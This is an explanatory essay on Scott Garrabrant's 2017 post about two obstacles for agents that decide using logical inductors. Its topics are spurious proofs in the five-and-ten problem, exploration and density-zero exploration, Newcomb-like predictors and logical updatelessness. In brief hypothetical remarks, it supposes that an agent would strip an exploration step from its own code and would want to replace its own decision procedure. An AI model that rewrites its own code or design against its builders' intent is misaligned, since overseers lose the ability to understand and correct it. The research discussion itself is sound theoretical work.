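# Garrabrant's two obstacles to a decision theory built on logical inductors

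## Logical induction and the decision problems it was meant to handle

Scott Garrabrant posted *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 17 April 2017. The post describes two problems for an agent that chooses actions using a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Such an agent gets no evidence about the actions it never takes, and nobody knows how to make it decide as though it had not yet learned the result of a computation.

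The hope that a theory of mathematical uncertainty would help with decisions predates logical induction by a few years. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something that it provably does not do. They had no satisfactory answer, but they thought it plausible that better reasoning about unproved mathematics would shed some light on the question. No satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed in 2014, but logical induction was a serious candidate two years later.

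### A stock market in sentences

Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as how a hidden coin has landed, but not ignorance about what follows from things one already knows. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability make a claim at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners are unsure of the digit until they compute it.

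*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) dealt with this by setting up an imaginary market.

The market gets its settled facts from the deductive process, a program that releases a growing list of sentences, D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. On each day n, the logical inductor posts a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%.

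Traders then try to make money at those prices. A trader is a program that lists its purchases and sales for day n in time polynomial in n. It can react to every price up to and including today's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. Continuity is needed because sentences can refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence can assert that its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at or above 50 cents, the market could not settle on any price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

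A trader exploits the market if it risks only a bounded loss but its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears in the deductive process on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times t, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. In general, the trader's holdings on each day n have a value under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is compatible with D_n by simple Boolean logic. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, over all days, is bounded below but not above.

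A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. That is the whole criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable prices of this kind exist by giving an algorithm for them. The algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, puts each on a budget, and gives later ones less weight. It then combines their orders into one trader and each day searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The order of the list is arbitrary, so whoever builds the inductor decides which traders start out rich, and the first obstacle depends on this freedom.

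### What the criterion guarantees, and when

Because of this condition, a logical inductor can forecast what a piece of code will do before anything has run it. This is useful for decision theory because the code may be an agent's. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, one can prove it by running the program, but the run may take longer than anyone can wait. The price on day n of "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying such shares cheaply and collect later.

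Where no pattern is available, the prices reflect frequencies. For example, some digits of π are at positions too remote for anyone to compute in time. If no efficient test picks out the 7s among them, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.10. More generally, the prices are calibrated, so about 80% of the sentences priced near 80% turn out true, provided that the frequency converges.

A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. If a sentence's price on day n lies between two bounds by some margin, the day-n price of the claim that it lies between them tends to 1. For a self-referential sentence such as "my price on day n is below 0.80", the price converges to 0.80, so closely that no trader can predict which side it will fall on. An agent built on such prices can therefore assign probabilities to its own next action without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

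All of these are statements about the limit. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. There is also no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to come close to 1, since such a bound would let a program decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that.

Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out another gap, which concerns reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have said something about elliptic curves. After the proof in 1994, strict logic is no help with that question, because a falsehood implies everything. A logical inductor's answers to such questions are probably reasonable before the proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no theorem showing this. The gap is especially awkward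 for decision theory because, if an agent is a deterministic program, "the agent takes action a" is a mathematical claim about that program, and it is false for every action except one.

### From prices to a choice

To choose, an agent has to ask what it can expect *if* it takes a given action. A market answers questions with an "if" in them through conditional contracts. Say a trader buys "X given Y" at 0.40:

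| What happens | Trader's net result |
|---|---|
| Y is false | $0.00 (the bet lapses and the 40 cents come back) |
| Y and X are both true | +$0.60 |
| Y is true and X is false | −$0.40 |

A trader can do this without a special market, by buying one share of "X and Y" and selling 0.40 of a share of Y. If "X and Y" trades at 0.20 and Y at 0.50, the purchase costs 20 cents and the sale brings in 20 cents, so the package costs nothing upfront and has exactly the results in the table. The conditional price is P_n(X and Y) / P_n(Y), the textbook definition of conditional probability. Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1, and set it to 1 where P_n(Y) is zero. As the top row of the table shows, a trader who bought at an absurd price loses nothing when the condition fails.

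Expected values come from adding up prices. For a quantity U between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

E_n(U) = (1/n) × [P_n(U > 0) + P_n(U > 1/n) + … + P_n(U > (n−1)/n)].

If the market on day 10 assigns probability 1 to U being exactly 0.5, then the five claims from "U > 0" to "U > 0.4" have price 1, the other five have price 0, and the formula gives 5/10. Replacing every price in the formula with the price conditional on "A = a" gives E_n(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent's action A is a.

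The logical inductor agent computes this number for each available action and takes the action with the highest number. It faces one decision a day, so it has a chance to learn.

This rule, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, ranks each action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. Critics object that it favors actions that are good news over actions that cause good outcomes, and Soares and Fallenstein give an example. An agent that plays the stock market assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who predicts the agent perfectly, may send it a letter demanding $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying indicates that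 there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing indicates that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so the evidential agent pays. Causal decision theory, the main rival, considers only what an action causes, and it refuses because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

Evidential reasoning also has a more basic problem. An agent that is certain it will not take an action assigns that action probability zero, so the expectation conditional on that action becomes 0/0.

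### The five-and-ten problem

A problem that no human would find difficult shows most clearly how bad this can get. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version that originated with agents that reason by formal proof, without probabilities.

The agent knows its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent picks. It searches at length for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

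The culprit is Löb's theorem. Writing □P for "P is provable", it runs:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if one can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", then one can prove P. Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A sufficiently long search finds it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5, and the universe pays 5. The first half of P is true.
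3. The agent does not take the 10. "If it takes the 10 it gets 0" is then an implication with a false condition, and logic counts every such implication as true. The second half of P holds as well.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's own axioms are strong enough to establish this, and by Löb's theorem they prove P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true. But the agent rejects the $10 because of the sentence about the $10, and that sentence is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking does not fix the problem.

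The standard repair is the "chicken rule". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The rule also breaks the argument above at step 2. A proof that the agent takes the 5 would now have to show that the chicken rule did not apply first. That amounts to proving the axioms consistent from the axioms themselves, which Gödel showed is impossible for consistent axioms of this kind.

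The chicken rule does not always need to be a separate line of code. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first one it can prove one of its choices would bring about. If it could prove that it will not make a certain choice, it could also "prove" that this choice leads to the best outcome, and so would make it. A reader, cousin_it, commented under Garrabrant's post that an agent can do without the rule if it has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, though no real agent has one.

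Giving every action a small chance of being taken does not ensure that an agent evaluates those actions correctly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right has a positive probability, so the agent can condition on it without dividing by zero. But conditional on going right, the agent is broken, so the right-hand path looks terrible because of the damage rather than anything about the path itself.

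### Predictors and policies

**Newcomb's problem**, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, puts a predictor into the environment. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty if it expected the agent to take both. The money is already in place when the agent chooses. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000 on average, and one that takes both can expect $11,000.

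A copy of the agent's own program can serve as the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, an agent that reasons causally values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. But identical programs give identical outputs, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each.

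**Counterfactual mugging**, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, concerns what an agent should do after learning something. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails. Paying now gains nothing, so an agent that has updated on the result will refuse. Before the toss, though, being an agent that would pay was worth $4,950 on average.

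Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game that involves no strange benefactor. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time, so she does better by hiding low cards as well as high ones.

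**Updateless decision theory**, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, addresses all of these cases. The agent compares policies, which are rules that map each possible observation to an action, rather than asking which action is best given what it has observed. It scores the policies with the probabilities it held before learning anything, then does what the best one prescribes for its actual observation. It therefore pays the mugger and keeps its low card hidden. The theory also treats a choice as fixing the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, so the agent cooperates with its copy and leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

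Demski and Garrabrant note that this requires the earlier self whose probabilities are used to score the policies to be able to foresee every situation that may come up. A Bayesian prior meets this requirement because it contains all the possibilities from the start. But an agent that thinks of new possibilities as it goes along has no earlier self that knew enough to make all its decisions.

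## The first obstacle: an agent learns nothing about actions it never takes

An agent that reasons by proof can leave the $10 note on the table because of a valid proof about what would happen if it took the note. Garrabrant's first obstacle is that an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can fail in the same way.

The setup is about as simple as a decision can be. On day n the agent's action A_n is either 5 or 10, and its utility is

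U_n = A_n / 10,

so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The agent reads two expectations off the prices of a logical inductor. It takes the 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise it takes the 10.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads such an agent to take the 5 forever. So we can't prove, as we would like to, that the agent ends up taking the 10 whichever logical inductor it uses.

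### A bet that never comes due

Suppose the builder of the logical inductor gives one trader most of the money in the market. Every day, that trader spends as much as it needs to on conditional contracts to hold E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) near 0.5 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) near 0. No other trader has enough money to move these expectations much. The agent takes the 5 because 0.5 is greater than 0.

When the bets settle, the trader loses nothing on the contracts conditional on taking the 5, because they were accurate: the 5 does pay 0.5. The contracts conditional on taking the 10 were very inaccurate, but the agent did not take the 10, so they lapse and everyone gets their money back. The trader has as much money as it had the day before and can make the same bets again.

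A second trader with a more accurate estimate cannot correct the price. Suppose it computes that U_n would be 1 if the agent took the 10. It buys as many contracts as it can on "U_n is above 0.9, if the agent takes the 10", which are priced near zero. Those contracts lapse too, because the agent doesn't take the 10. The trader makes no profit from its correct prediction, so it gains no influence over later prices.

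The rich trader needs its money back before the next round, so Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process determines A_n and U_n by day n + 1. If the results take longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a subsequence of days, spaced widely enough for each bet to settle before the next.

None of this violates the definition of a logical inductor, because nobody can profit from a contract that always lapses. *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the old axioms plus that sentence, but this theorem doesn't constrain what the agent believes about the 10. The sentence here is "A_n = 10", which is false, and the deductive process eventually refutes it. The axioms plus a refuted sentence contradict each other, and for contradictory axioms any prices satisfy the definition.

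### How special is the example?

Only some logical inductors mislead the agent in this way, and the payoffs are so simple that a reader may suspect a trick. Two commenters on the post raised this concern.

cousin_it had pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle needs no chicken rule, and thought this suggested that the first obstacle is a problem with the approximation, not with the ideal that a logical inductor approximates. Sam Eisenstat replied that ideas from the proof-based setting handle the example as Garrabrant wrote it. It is easy to prove that if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1. Suppose the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved, and its prices obey the rules of propositional logic. Then "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must have the same price as "A_n = 10". The conditional probability is the ratio of those two prices, so it is 1, and no amount of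 money can push it to 0.

Eisenstat did not think this solved the real problem. The example stands in for decisions where the agent cannot prove what an action would bring, at least not with the computing power it has, and must generalize from past cases. In those decisions, no proved sentence keeps the price fixed. Eisenstat thought these decisions would require new ideas.

The other reader, William_S, asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the difficulty or just one way for things to go wrong. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of a logical inductor are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often do something like a worst-case analysis, with a hostile trader that has enough money. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. This expectation rested partly on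 the suspected "malignancy" of the universal prior, a distribution that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. The worry is that some of those hypotheses predict well for a long time and then mislead the agent at a moment that matters. The rich trader is a bit like such a hypothesis, because every bet it has settled was a good one.

### Trying every action now and then

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take the 10 occasionally, so that the bets on it come due. Garrabrant's exploring agent goes through four steps and stops at the first that applies:

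1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the 5.
4. Take the 10.

Steps 1 and 2 are the counterpart of the chicken rule, except that this agent actually has to carry out its threat, which a consistent proof-based agent never has to do.

The agent needs no source of randomness to explore. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the rich trader has led the agent to prefer the 5. If the price of "A_n = 10" fell clearly below 0.01, step 2 would make the agent take the 10, and traders who had bought the sentence at that price would make a large profit. If the price stayed clearly above 0.01, the agent would take the 5 and the sellers would profit. So the price stays near 0.01, and the agent takes the 10 on roughly one day in a hundred, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

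On each of those days the rich trader has to pay. It has sold claims such as "U_n is above 0.9, if the agent takes the 10" for next to nothing, the claims turn out true, and it owes a dollar on every one. It cannot survive this indefinitely. The traders that priced the 10 correctly collect the money, E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) rises toward 1, and the agent switches to the 10. After that it takes the 5 only by way of exploration. (Garrabrant's exact statement is that the lower density of the days on which it takes the 5 is at most ε. In other words, the running share of such days keeps returning to about ε or less, however long one waits.)

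William_S wondered whether one could get the same effect without making the agent do anything it thinks is bad. Before each decision, the market could add new traders with enough money to bet on every action and keep its probability at or above ε. This was meant to make the problematic trader lose its wealth, but Eisenstat did not see how it could. A conditional contract lapses when its condition fails, whatever probability the market gave that condition, so the trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the action.

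So the agent must actually take actions that look bad to it. At ε = 0.01, it will take about ten such actions in a thousand decisions, and Garrabrant notes that even one could be disastrous.

### When the prediction matters

Garrabrant considered another problem with exploration more serious. An exploring agent can take an action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule requires it, and the action's consequences may depend on which reason applies. For example, maximizing expected utility may take a different amount of computing time than following the exploration rule. More importantly, other agents may be able to predict one and not the other.

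To show what goes wrong, Garrabrant keeps the exploring agent and changes the utility to

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10 than for taking the 5. But it gets far more if the market *predicted* that it would take the 5. This is basically Newcomb's problem with the agent's own logical inductor as the predictor, so the predictor has exactly as much information as the agent.

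With ε = 0.01, the prediction P_n(A_n = 5) is about 0.99 if the agent has settled on the 5 and about 0.01 if it has settled on the 10. The four possible utilities are:

| | Agent usually takes the 5 | Agent usually takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the 5 today | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| It takes the 10 today | 0.109 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 gets about 0.104 a day, more than nine times as much as one that usually takes the 10, which gets about 0.011. But the agent can't compare the two columns by exploring. The market posts its prediction beforehand, without information about whether the agent will explore that day, so exploring only moves the agent up or down within one column. In both columns, the 10 is better by 0.005.

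Suppose the agent starts out taking the 5. On the rare days when it explores by taking the 10, it gets 0.109 instead of 0.104. Traders respond, the expected utility conditional on taking the 10 rises above that conditional on taking the 5, and the agent switches. The market then learns to predict that the agent will take the 10, and the agent's utility drops to 0.011. The agent cannot switch back, because it gets only 0.006 whenever it explores by taking the 5. The prices accurately predict what happens on exploration days throughout, but they give no information about what would happen if the agent took the 5 reliably.

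This is an odd result for an evidential agent, which normally takes only the opaque box because its choice is evidence about the prediction. Exploration was supposed to give the agent evidence about each action, but the exploratory choices are uncorrelated with the prediction, which removes the connection that the evidential argument depends on. A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would restore that connection, because it would predict the 5 on exactly the days when the agent took it. The utility would then be 0.105 on those days and 0.010 on the others.

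Garrabrant finds the same failure when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The payoffs are the same as in the game between identical programs, and both agents begin by cooperating, for 2 each. Occasionally the first agent explores by defecting. The opponent cannot predict this and still cooperates, so the first agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection and defects more and more itself. The first agent treats this as unrelated to its own choice, because its exploratory moves never changed what the opponent did on the same day, so it keeps defecting and both end up with 1.

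### Exploring less and less

The loss from exploration is easier to deal with than the prediction problem. A repair called density-zero exploration, which goes back to Garrabrant, appeared in August 2017. It is meant to have the agent explore infinitely often, so that no hostile trader can hold out forever, but on a share of days that shrinks to zero, so that in the long run the agent loses nothing by exploring.

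It is natural to try letting the exploration rate fall over time, say to 2^−n on day n. That is too fast. The expected number of explorations over all time is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so a rich enough trader can pay for the few that occur and go on misleading the agent afterwards.

An exploration rate of 1/n stops a trader that bets against a good action every day, but not one that bets only on selected days. The rate falls to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a trader that bets every day will eventually lose all its money, however much it starts with. But suppose the agent's most important decisions come on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A trader that interferes only on those days faces exploration at rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again sum to 1, so it can keep the agent away from the good action on all of those days.

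If the agent explores by checking whether a price is below the threshold, as in steps 1 and 2, the hostile traders can even stop it from exploring on those days. One trader holds down the expected utility of the 10. Another buys just enough shares of "A_n = 10" to keep the price slightly above 1/n. The exploration step then never applies, so the agent takes the 5 and the shares are worthless. But each share costs only about 1/n, and these costs add up to a bounded amount over the days 2, 4, 8, …. The same scheme works against any quickly computable rate that goes to zero, even one that falls more slowly than 1/n, if the days are far enough apart.

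The repair is to give every simple set of days an exploration schedule of its own. For a set X of days, let

X_n = 1/k if day n is the k-th day in X, and X_n = 0 if day n is not in X.

Now choose a computable probability distribution p over all the efficiently computable infinite sets of days, with p(X) above zero for every one of them. (One can get such a distribution by assigning probabilities to programs that provably run in polynomial time.) On day n, the agent explores with probability

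Σ p(X) · X_n,

where the sum runs over all those sets.

On the k-th day of any set X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. Over all of X, these probabilities sum to at least p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite however small p(X) is. A trader that interferes on every day in X therefore goes broke. Sets that are hard to compute do not matter, because a polynomial-time trader could not pick out those days either.

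The total rate still goes to zero. Each X_n goes to zero because k keeps growing, and the weights p(X) add up to 1, so finitely many sets carry nearly all the weight. The contributions of those sets eventually become negligible, and the remaining sets have too little total weight to contribute much at any point.

For example, suppose the set {2, 4, 8, …} has weight 0.001. Day 1,048,576 is the 20th day in the set, so the agent explores on that day with a probability of at least 0.001/20, or 0.00005. That is about fifty times the 0.000001 that the plain 1/n rule would give, but still very little. If no other set contributed anything, the agent would have to go through about 10^434 days in this set before the expected number of explorations reached 1. Like the theorems about logical inductors, this guarantee concerns only the limit and gives no useful bound on how long a rich trader can mislead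 the agent.

An agent that explores less also has less reliable estimates for the actions it rarely takes. *Musings on Exploration*, a post from April 2018, points out that conditioning on an unlikely action means dividing by a small probability, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the numerator shifts the conditional probability by 0.1.

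In March 2018 a doubt arose about whether the agent would explore infinitely often under this scheme. The natural proof uses a trader in the market. If the agent explored only finitely often on some set of days, the trader could sell shares of "the agent explores today" on each of those days and make unlimited money. But this proof may fail if it takes very long to find out whether the agent explored. A trader that keeps selling in the meantime accumulates unlimited potential debts, while one that waits for each result may trade on so few days that its total profit stays bounded.

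An update to the original post withdrew this doubt. The proof needs only a sparser sequence of days f(1), f(2), f(3), … for which the result from day f(n) is known by roughly day f(n + 1). Garrabrant and colleagues call this condition good feedback, and had already used it to show that a logical inductor's prices are unbiased on such sequences. If the agent explores infinitely often on the sparser days, it also explores infinitely often on any set of days that contains them.

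### Actions that cannot be undone

Density-zero exploration assumes that actions have only short-term effects. If an action would permanently destroy everything of value, the agent should never take it. Density-zero exploration makes the agent take every action infinitely often, so making exploration rarer only delays the disaster.

*Musings on Exploration* makes this the main argument against exploration steps and gives three examples of actions not worth trying: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent with an exploration step would probably also remove it from its own code once it understood the danger. The post's alternative is to explore only where the agent expects the information to be worth the loss and does not expect a trap. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment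 by its simplicity, works like this. But the idea can't even be stated for the logical inductor agent, which scores each day separately and has no total over time that a trap could ruin.

Without exploration steps, though, an agent can get stuck. Leike and Hutter had found that this can happen to AIXI if its prior gives a high probability to a world that punishes any departure from one fixed sequence of actions. The agent follows the sequence forever and never finds out that the threat was empty. The rich trader's trick works the same way. The post's solution is to have the agent defer to a human early on, whenever it suspects a trap.

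One commenter replied that the agent can learn from similar but simpler agents instead of doing most of the exploring itself. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 that faces the five-and-ten problem can simulate one of size 10^999 in the same situation and see what each choice leads to. Each agent has some chance of exploring into a disaster, but few of them will. The answer was that the standard exploring agent still explores infinitely often, even if it learns faster from the simpler agents. Learning from simpler agents also seems to work much better for five-and-ten, where the agent can compute the whole situation, than for a nuclear arsenal. Another commenter doubted that an agent would delete its exploration step if it could see that it needs the step to reason about its alternatives.

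The objection applies beyond logical inductors. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also requires a rational agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often.

Density-zero exploration does nothing to solve the prediction problem, because rarer exploration is no easier for the market to predict. In the Newcomb-like case, the agent still settles on the 10, and its utility approaches 0.010 as its exploration rate falls to zero, while an agent that reliably took the 5 would approach 0.105. To address this, *Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, proposes that the agent decide from the perspective of a market that has run for less time, so that agents with more computing time can predict when it will explore.

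## The second obstacle: no way to set aside the result of a computation

The exploring agent did badly in the Newcomb-like case because the market could not foresee when the agent would explore. In Garrabrant's second problem, the predictor can foresee every exploratory move, but the agent still gets a small payoff because it knows a fact that the predictor does not.

### A bit that only the agent knows

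Each day has a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent uses a logical inductor P_n, and its deductive process has released all the bits up to and including b_n. (A computable process cannot produce truly random bits, but Garrabrant notes that one can give the deductive process and the traders access to an outside source.)

The predictor uses another logical inductor, Q_n. It has far more computing power but receives the bits much later, so on day n it still gives each value of b_n a probability of one half. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if it were told either value. The agent again chooses between the 5 and the 10, and its utility is

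U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

If the bit is 0, the agent gets 0.005 or 0.010, and the prediction has no effect. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a bonus of 0.1, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 is therefore like paying the mugger in counterfactual mugging, because the agent gives up 0.005 for a bonus it could receive only if the bit had been 1.

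With an accurate predictor and no exploration, the four possible policies pay as follows:

| Policy | Utility if b_n = 0 | Utility if b_n = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the 10 on a 0 and the 5 on a 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

Suppose the agent starts with the best policy, which averages 0.0575. On a day when the bit is 0, it explores by taking the 10 and gets 0.010 instead of 0.005. The traders respond, and the agent learns to take the 10 on such days. The predictor foresees this, so the bonus disappears on days when the bit is 1, and the agent's utility on those days drops from 0.110 to 0.010. Taking the 5 on those days would only lower its utility by another 0.005, since the bonus depends on what the agent would have done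 if the bit had been 0. So the agent settles on always taking the 10, with an average of 0.010.

Garrabrant makes the predictor strong to separate this failure from the one in the Newcomb-like case. An agent that has not yet learned b_n can face the same predictor. The predictor foresees its exploration, so exploring into the 5 earns the bonus whenever the bit turns out to be 1. The 5 is then worth 0.055 on average and the 10 only 0.010, so this agent learns to take the 5. (Garrabrant writes that it would converge to the 10. That appears to be a slip, because by the post's own argument the predictor rewards exploring into the 5 and punishes exploring into the 10.) The agent therefore gets 0.045 less a day if it knows the bit.

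### Secrets, poker and commitments

Garrabrant argues that situations like this come up all the time, while admitting that the problem may look contrived. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still want to act like a person who might know one. For example, an official who refuses to comment on any rumor, even a false one, suffers a small social penalty each time, but the official's silence then doesn't reveal when a rumor is true. Poker players face the same problem whenever they decide how to play a weak hand, because their opponents use their play with weak hands to interpret their play with strong ones.

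Reflective stability is a more important reason. The day before the bit arrives, the agent can work out that it will take the 10 either way and get 0.010. If it could bind itself to take the 5 if the bit is 0, it would expect 0.0575, so it would want to replace its own decision procedure. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for our ability to understand what an agent built on it would do.

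### Why there is no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent could solve the hidden-bit problem with updateless decision theory. For this agent, learning the bit only means conditioning its prior, so it can go back to that prior and use it to score the policies in the table.

Setting aside the result of a computation is much harder. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a post from 2009, replaces the mugger's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, with an even digit counting as tails. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the $100. To anyone who hasn't computed the digit, this bet is as good as the one on a coin. Once they have computed it, the bet looks, in the words of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, "like being asked to pay up because 2+2=4".

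An ordinary Bayesian prior doesn't help, because it is already certain of every digit of π. A logical inductor can be uncertain about a digit, but its early prices are not a prior in the sense that updateless decision theory needs. A Bayesian's later beliefs are its earlier ones conditioned on evidence, whereas a logical inductor's prices also change because the market has had more time to compute. The guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues proved also concern only the limit, so they allow any beliefs during the market's first million days. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, conclude that a policy chosen using the earliest beliefs would be basically arbitrary.

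Policy selection runs the market for a while before choosing a policy, but it's unclear how long to run it. Suppose the mugger's bet is about whether some large number is prime. The agent should know enough arithmetic to understand the bet, but not enough to know the answer. Between those two points, the agent could run many quick tests that shift the odds, such as checking whether the number is divisible by 3, and nothing in the problem determines how many it should run.

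Demski and colleagues point out a further difficulty. A policy has to specify an action for everything the agent might learn. For an agent that learns by thinking, that means every state its beliefs might be in. On any given day, the market gives meaningful prices to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any of the sentences priced. The market therefore has no meaningful probabilities for the possibilities that updateless decision theory has to average over.

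### Universal inductors already know the digits

Garrabrant had hoped that universal inductors would supply the missing prior. *Universal Inductors* defines them as computable sequences of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s that satisfy the logical induction criterion without being given any theorems. To turn one into a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, you assign each sentence a place in the string and condition each day's distribution on a 1 in the place of every theorem proved by that day. Conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of set theory instead gives a logical inductor for set theory. The unconditioned distributions still change from day to day, but on any given day the agent can set the proved theorems aside by using that day's unconditioned distribution.

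Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent on this basis, with two parts. One outputs logical facts. The other chooses a policy that maps each possible collection of such facts to an action, scoring policies with the universal inductor's unconditioned distribution.

The attempt fails when the mugger uses a digit of π. A short program can print all the digits of π, but a string that matches π for a billion places and then departs from it needs a longer program. A powerful universal inductor gives simpler strings more probability, so once a string has matched π for long enough, the inductor gives a high probability to the string continuing as π, even without any axioms of arithmetic. If the digit is in fact even, the unconditioned distribution already gives that a probability near 1, so the expected value of paying the mugger is about −$100. Garrabrant attributed the failure to a universal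 inductor being uncertain about which axioms hold, when logical updatelessness requires uncertainty about what a computation will output.

Later in 2017 Garrabrant gave a more general explanation of the difficulty. In the simple models where updateless decision theory works, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing the world. It can therefore draw up a complete table of what to do after each observation, and its later selves only have to look up the answer. An agent that learns by thinking becomes more capable over time. It can't draw up a table that covers everything its later selves might work out, so it has to choose a program for them to run, which in effect hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

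Garrabrant therefore classed logical updatelessness as a problem of "robust delegation", the task of getting a more powerful agent to do what a limited one wants. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. To be reflectively stable, an agent would have to have the same goals and rules at every stage. These would have to be simple enough for the earliest stage to follow, and the much more capable later stages would have to keep serving them.

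### Judging a strategy by its average

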